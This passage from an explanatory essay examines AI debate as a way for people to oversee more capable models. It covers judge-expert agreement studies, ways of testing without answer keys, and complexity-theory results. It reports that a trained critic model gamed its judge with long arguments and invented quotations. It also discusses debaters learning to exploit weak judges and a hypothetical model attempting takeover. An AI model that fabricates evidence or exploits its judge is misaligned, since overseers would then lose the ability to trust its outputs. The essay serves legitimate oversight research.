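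The critic also learned bad habits. Until the researchers limited its length, it won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which swayed the judge. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the critic had trouble convincing the judge of the truth, even on problems with clear right answers.

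### Two committees and the same papers

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the quality of a piece of research is usually open to dispute. Leike cited reviews at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as evidence that evaluation is easy. The conference has tested its reviewers twice by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. In 2021, they disagreed about 23 per cent of 882 papers.

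The two committees agreed noticeably more often than they would have by chance, but most of their agreement was on rejections, because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepted just under a quarter of the papers in 2021, each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI system that one committee rewarded for good papers would be learning partly from chance, because its rewards would depend on which committee it happened to get.

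*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in research funding. Experts often disagree sharply about a proposal, and reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, so a proposal can benefit from having no real expert among its reviewers. The paper treats the average expert score after a panel discussion as the closest practical approximation to a correct answer.

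### How well models judge research

Researchers increasingly use AI judges to score research ideas, and check these judges against experts. One way to do this is to calculate the correlation between the AI and expert scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports this correlation for 50 research proposals, and *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 72 research ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) instead measures how often experts and an AI judge preferred the same one of two AI-generated reports.

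| What they judged | Experts compared with each other | AI judges compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 research proposals | Correlation of 0.56 | Correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 for the three best judges |
| 72 research ideas | Correlation of 0.57 | Correlation of 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra |
| 10 pairs of research reports | Same choice 58% of the time | Same choice 68% of the time for GPT-5.5 |

AI judges seem to match experts about as well as experts match each other, which is a low standard. For the 50 proposals, the AI judges were compared with the average of two experts' scores, which is easier to match than one expert's scores because some of the experts' individual quirks cancel out. If a third expert agreed with each of these two as much as they agreed with each other, the third expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the average, slightly higher than any AI judge's.

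The figures for the ten pairs may also overstate the AI judge's ability. Suppose 70 per cent of experts prefer the same report in each pair. Two experts chosen at random will then agree 58 per cent of the time, while a judge who always picks the more popular report will agree with an expert 70 per cent of the time. So an AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by predicting the majority view, whether or not the majority is right.

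The largest study found much weaker agreement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI systems had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, and collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. When asked which of two hypotheses was more novel, the AI judges agreed with the scientists 53 to 61 per cent of the time. The AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The scientists were assessing extensions of their own work, and the judges were older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, so it isn't clear how much of the gap newer models have closed.

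AI judges also share mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70 per cent of the time on every criterion, including those where they matched experts poorly. The paper suggests that both rewarded fluent writing and neat formatting and paid too little attention to whether the cited literature supported the claims. The experts agreed with each other about a review's overall usefulness 86 per cent of the time, so some judgement tasks are much less fuzzy than choosing between research reports.

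Detailed criteria seem to help. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), an AI judge scored ten research reports on a total of 254 specific criteria. Five people reviewed each score together with the judge's reasons, and 97.5 per cent of their verdicts called the score reasonable. People who have just read a plausible reason for a score are more likely to accept that score than to reach it themselves, so this figure isn't comparable to the rate of agreement between independent experts. Someone also has to choose the criteria. A council could get consistent scores for its forty pages on 25 criteria and still disagree about whether fairness to people without a bus service should have been one of them.

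### Testing without an answer key

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose right answers they can know. Rahman and colleagues selected claims that someone could verify from reliable sources and whose answers wouldn't soon change. The benchmark in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) filters out statements containing words such as "better" or "effective" unless they come with a measurable criterion.

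The debate experiments therefore test whether judges can recognise answers that are already fixed. They provide evidence about the quality of judges and debaters, but not about whether real questions have correct answers, because the researchers removed questions with doubtful answers beforehand. None of the experiments asked judges, for example, whether a city should adopt a policy. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. They expect such tasks to be harder, because judges may find it more difficult to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer.

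Using expert opinion as the answer key lets researchers study fuzzier questions, but it hides any mistake that the experts share. Suppose the experts are wrong about 20 of 100 questions because of a common misconception. A judge who was always right would score 80 per cent, while one who shared the misconception would score 100.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise and have known answers. One is to use tasks that only experts in a field can judge well. Researchers would ask non-experts to judge the work with and without a debate, then measure how closely their verdicts matched the experts'. For example, councillors could assess traffic forecasts from several cities, and transport economists could supply the answer key. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is similar in that its judges knew little about the subjects, but no experts had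 verified the statements.

This method can show that debate raises novices to the level of experts, but not that it takes anyone further. In 1880, a judge who doubted that light needed an aether to travel through would have lost marks under an answer key written by leading physicists. The method also requires reliable experts, and the NeurIPS results suggest that experts often judge research quality unreliably. Finally, novices mostly lack knowledge that experts could explain to them. A system that reasons in ways no expert can follow might create a different kind of gap, and closing the gap between novices and experts would be limited evidence that debate could close that one too.

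The other substitute is research finished after a model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised the results, but researchers know them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI agent the notes, meeting records and code from a partly completed project and comparing how well it continues with how well people did. They also suggest asking non-experts to work with AI help on problems that have already been solved, to test different ways of reviewing the agents' work. They propose using older, weaker models in some experiments because newer models have seen more of the literature, which leaves fewer unseen results to test them on.

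Testing judges on questions that research has since settled can expose a mistake that all the experts share, because the correct answers can come from an experiment instead of expert opinion. For example, scoring judgements made in 1880 against Michelson and Morley's 1887 result would have rewarded a judge who doubted the aether. But people still have to interpret the results, and these tests can use only settled questions, which were probably easier to settle than the rest. A finished project also shows where one line of research led, while a research manager often wants to know whether a different line would have been better.

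For the council, the equivalent would be a city that introduced a congestion charge after the model's training data ended. Researchers could use its traffic counts to check whether debates about similar charges lead judges to accurate forecasts, but not whether the charge was fair to the people who could no longer afford to drive into the centre.

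## What the theorems can be used for

Experiments can't measure a judge's accuracy on questions without known answers, and they can't test AI systems that don't exist yet. A theorem can cover both, but critics call the debate theorem merely suggestive. They usually accept the mathematics and agree that it may point researchers to methods worth trying, but they deny that it is evidence that those methods will work when a person judges real questions. On this view, a council that learned of the theorem might reasonably pay for a trial of debate, but would have no more reason than before to believe whichever side won a debate about its congestion charge.

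Irving and colleagues claimed little more than this in the original debate proposal. They intended debate for "fuzzy humans as judges" and wrote that "we can gain intuition about the model by replacing the human" with an algorithm. They called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and didn't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They said it was an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting.

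### Literal and analogical readings

In 2020, readers of Hubinger's post on alignment proposals debated how literally to take such proofs. One commenter took them literally and argued that nobody can build the optimal models that the safety arguments are about, because machines can't solve problems outside P.

Rohin Shah replied that P in these proofs stands for whatever a person can do. The commenter's premise then becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The commenter answered that P had to be taken literally, because the proofs give the person polynomial-time tasks that people don't normally do. Shah responded that if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve only problems in P, no machine can solve a problem that people can't. Shah suggested dropping one of the two assumptions, and thought the assumption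 about people was clearly wrong, since they run out of time on large problems.

In Shah's view, the proofs show how a method could outperform its judge. He therefore preferred the original debate proof, in which the debaters narrow down a disagreement, to Hubinger's step-by-step simulations of a computer.

Hubinger also described the proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory. He agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones, but thought the solution was to find guarantees that hold for non-optimal models too. Doubly-efficient debate later met part of this need by limiting how much computation the honest debater needs. Objecting that the proofs don't literally apply to real models is therefore a poor argument against using them as analogies, but it identified a real gap in the theory.

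Another commenter saw no obvious correspondence between the abstract model and a real AI system, which has a finite number of bits and receives inputs of limited size, and thought that any connection was worth describing in detail. That is a fair demand, and how much detail is needed depends on what someone wants to use the theorem for.

### Explaining why an opponent helps

The debate theorem explains how a judge could reach the right verdict on an enormous tree of arguments by following a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, but even without understanding the moves, an amateur can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and make a reasonable guess about which of them is better.

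This explanation implies that debaters should not be allowed to switch answers. In the holiday debate, suppose Alice answered Bob's case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. That would be a sensible response to a good point in ordinary conversation, but in a debate Alice should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. If debaters could keep switching answers, one path would no longer provide evidence about the whole tree.

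Irving and his co-authors also tried the mechanism on a very simple judge, a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two AI agents competed to influence its answer by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. But this judge lacked information rather than computing time, so the experiment didn't test the advantage the theorem describes.

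A mechanism that could work in theory may also not be the one that helps in practice. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique helped judges as much as a longer exchange, so the improvement can't have come from narrowing a disagreement over many turns. The comparison with Go assumes a judge who always counts the score correctly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained for long enough against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes, and then loses badly to strong players. Debaters trained to persuade a weak judge could similarly learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

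### Ruling out methods that fail under ideal conditions

Shah thought that finding a proposal's complexity class was a worthwhile check even though the theorems wouldn't apply directly to reality. He compared it to a convergence proof in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Such a proof shows that an algorithm would eventually find the best strategy under ideal conditions, such as unlimited data and computing power. Those conditions never hold, but Shah had much more faith in an algorithm that started with such a proof and that researchers then modified based on experiments.

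A method that fails with perfect participants is unlikely to succeed with imperfect ones. For example, a model that perfectly imitates a person's answers can do no better than those answers, except that training may average out some random errors. Making the model larger won't change this, so a developer who wants answers beyond a person's ability can rule out pure imitation without running an experiment.

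Irving similarly uses relativisation to filter training methods. In a forum answer collected in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, he matches training methods to complexity classes and says the properties of those classes informally constrain which methods are practical.

Hubinger's ranking can't rule out a proposal in this way, because it gives only lower bounds on what each proposal can do. Ruling one out requires a proven upper bound.

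Even a proof that a method fails can mislead if the failure depends on conditions that the real task doesn't share. An earlier result showed that one-prover methods can fail with a black box, but Chen and colleagues then showed that one prover is enough when the conclusion would survive a few wrong answers. The council could therefore reasonably rule out a one-prover method for a plan with a single decisive legal question, but not for a review of 400 studies.

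### Finding the assumption to change

A formal model can help researchers work out why a method fails. Barnes and colleagues came across obfuscated arguments in their experiments with human debaters, and theorists later formalised the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* traces the failure to the earlier model's assumption that the debaters can find out the answer to every question in Alice's transcript. The extended model drops this assumption.

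After isolating this assumption, Brown-Cohen and Irving could work out on paper when one remedy would succeed, namely letting Bob set test questions he can already answer. They found a case where he couldn't produce such a question. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a string that looks random. If the disputed question asks for an input that scrambles to a fixed target, such as a row of zeros, Bob would have to find such an input himself to know the answer to a similar question, and finding one is what makes the question hard.

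The difficulty disappears if each question can have its own target. Bob can then choose any input, scramble it and use the result as the target. He knows the answer, and Alice can't distinguish his target from a random one. This suggests that the remedy might work for questions that leave Bob some freedom in choosing the target, which is much more useful to a designer than the general advice that Bob needs good test questions.

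They also considered requiring the debaters to handle every question in a reversed form, so that Bob could pick any answer and reverse the test if the answer failed it. This demanded too much, because a debater who could easily answer a question might have no practical way to answer the reversed one. For example, a fast program can determine whether a road map has a route of at most k roads between two towns, but determining whether there is a route of more than k roads that never visits a town twice is NP-hard.

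The 2026 lower bound on random checks is useful for the same reason. It shows theorists that further progress requires giving up the black-box model of human judgement. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some of the best-known results in complexity theory are obstacles of this kind. He mentioned three barriers to settling P versus NP, each of which shows why a family of proof methods can't succeed. He wants alignment researchers to value negative results as highly as positive ones, because an obstacle can guide the search for a better method or give people a reason to slow down.

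The history of obfuscated arguments also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that a formal model helps people examine the assumptions they have written down much more than it helps them notice what they have left out. According to Irving, the obfuscated arguments problem is easy to model in theory, but it took experiments to reveal it.

### Guarantees like those in cryptography

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope debate protocols can eventually offer guarantees like those of cryptographic protocols. Many security proofs show how to turn any successful attack on a system into a solution to a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct, but the belief is stated explicitly, so anyone can try to refute it.

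Doubly-efficient debate has one advantage over such systems, which is that its guarantee against lies doesn't require any problem to be hard. Alice loses when she lies even if she has unlimited computing power. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about people and training that are harder to test than the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

| | Digital signature scheme | Doubly-efficient debate |
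|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Someone forges a signature | A false answer wins |
| What the guarantee assumes | A certain mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker | People judge each step correctly, and the honest debater plays well |
| How people can test the assumption | Experts try to solve the problem | Researchers compare judges with a more reliable source, if one exists |
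| Whether the real system follows the proof's instructions | Yes, apart from programming mistakes | Only if training produces the right strategy |

Cryptographers can publish a large number and challenge anyone to factor it. If someone succeeds, nobody can dispute the result, because multiplying the factors gives the original number. The council couldn't hold a similar contest on whether its judges correctly assess fairness to drivers, because if a challenger presented an apparent mistake, the councillors could reply that their judgement was right.

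Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that a proof about a protocol doesn't guarantee that an AI system trained with it will behave exactly as intended. They claim, more modestly, that such proofs give rigorous evidence for preferring one training method to another and can set clear limits on how things can go wrong. These limits are useful for investigating failures. If a false answer wins under a protocol with a proof, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false, so investigators can check those assumptions to find the cause. But the proof limits only the failures that its model includes. For example, it doesn't cover an AI system that debates honestly and then behaves badly when given a different task.

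### Systems that nobody has built

Irving's case for theory doesn't depend on guarantees that strong. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligent AI systems, which would be far more capable than people. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said researchers need to "buy the future", meaning to learn about such systems before they exist. He described three ways to do this. The first, which AI companies mostly use, is to study the most advanced models they can train. The second is to design small experiments that reproduce a problem researchers expect later. The third is to model a superintelligent system mathematically and work out how a training method would affect it.

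Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, similarly argues that people need theoretical analysis to establish when guarantees about generally capable AI systems would hold, because those systems don't exist yet. Nayebi derives upper and lower bounds on how much computation alignment requires as the numbers of objectives and agents vary.

Irving thinks experiments on current systems may miss problems that appear in later ones, and that developers may not get a second chance to fix them. In his example, one in five attempts to build a more capable model produces a weak one, and one in five produces a model that tries to take over the world. Developers will eventually notice a weak model and try again, but they may be unable to recover from a takeover attempt. Theory could therefore be valuable even if it predicted only some of the serious failures.

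He also thinks AI companies neglect theory because decades of success in machine learning have led them to trust experiments. He admits they may be right, and wants people to pursue both theory and experiments. This is a reason to put some effort into theory, but not to believe what any particular theorem seems to imply about superintelligence.

Irving said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy model, that the scalable oversight methods in use would work for a system with superintelligent heuristics (mental shortcuts). The proofs about debate don't contradict him, because they assume conditions that such a system might not meet, like short transcripts or stable arguments.

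Irving expects AI to speed up this work, since computers can check proofs and developers can therefore train AI systems to find them. He thinks people would then spend more of their time looking for good definitions. But a proof checker can't test whether a definition of "superintelligent heuristics" resembles anything a future system will do, and a correct proof about the wrong model would still mislead people who relied on it. Theorists would have to make the fuzzy judgement of how good the model is themselves.

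He takes some encouragement from physics, where people can describe a steel beam accurately without describing its atoms. A good theory of alignment might similarly leave out most details of how an AI system is built. But engineers trust beam theory because they have loaded many beams and measured how far they bend. No such measurements are available for superintelligent systems, so trust in a model of them has to rest on its predictions about systems people can test.

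### Predictions that could fail

An analogy is more than a suggestion when people can check its premises on the real task and it gives predictions that could prove false. The PSPACE theorem gives no such predictions for the council. A problem's complexity class doesn't depend on any finite set of questions, so a hundred failed debates about congestion charges would be consistent with the theorem.

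Results that give numbers for a particular argument are more useful. For example, when Alice cites 66 of 99 papers for a false claim that needs a majority, checking one of the 66 at random should expose an error at least about 26 per cent of the time. Researchers could collect 200 such claims that a large team of experts had already found to be false. If the judges were accurate, one check per claim should expose errors in at least about 51 claims on average. If the judges exposed only 20, chance would be very unlikely to explain the shortfall. Since the protocol fixes how Bob chooses each paper, the researchers would have good reason to suspect the judges' accuracy, and could ask the large team to review the same papers.

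The council could test its own premises in a similar way. It could ask specialists to repeat a sample of its officers' judgements about the revenue forecast, and calculate how many of the forecast's assumptions would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. To test Bob, it could pay people and AI systems to write forecasts they know are false but that he can't refute. The longer they failed, the more reasonable it would be to rely on him, although two years of expert review missed the weakness in HAWK.
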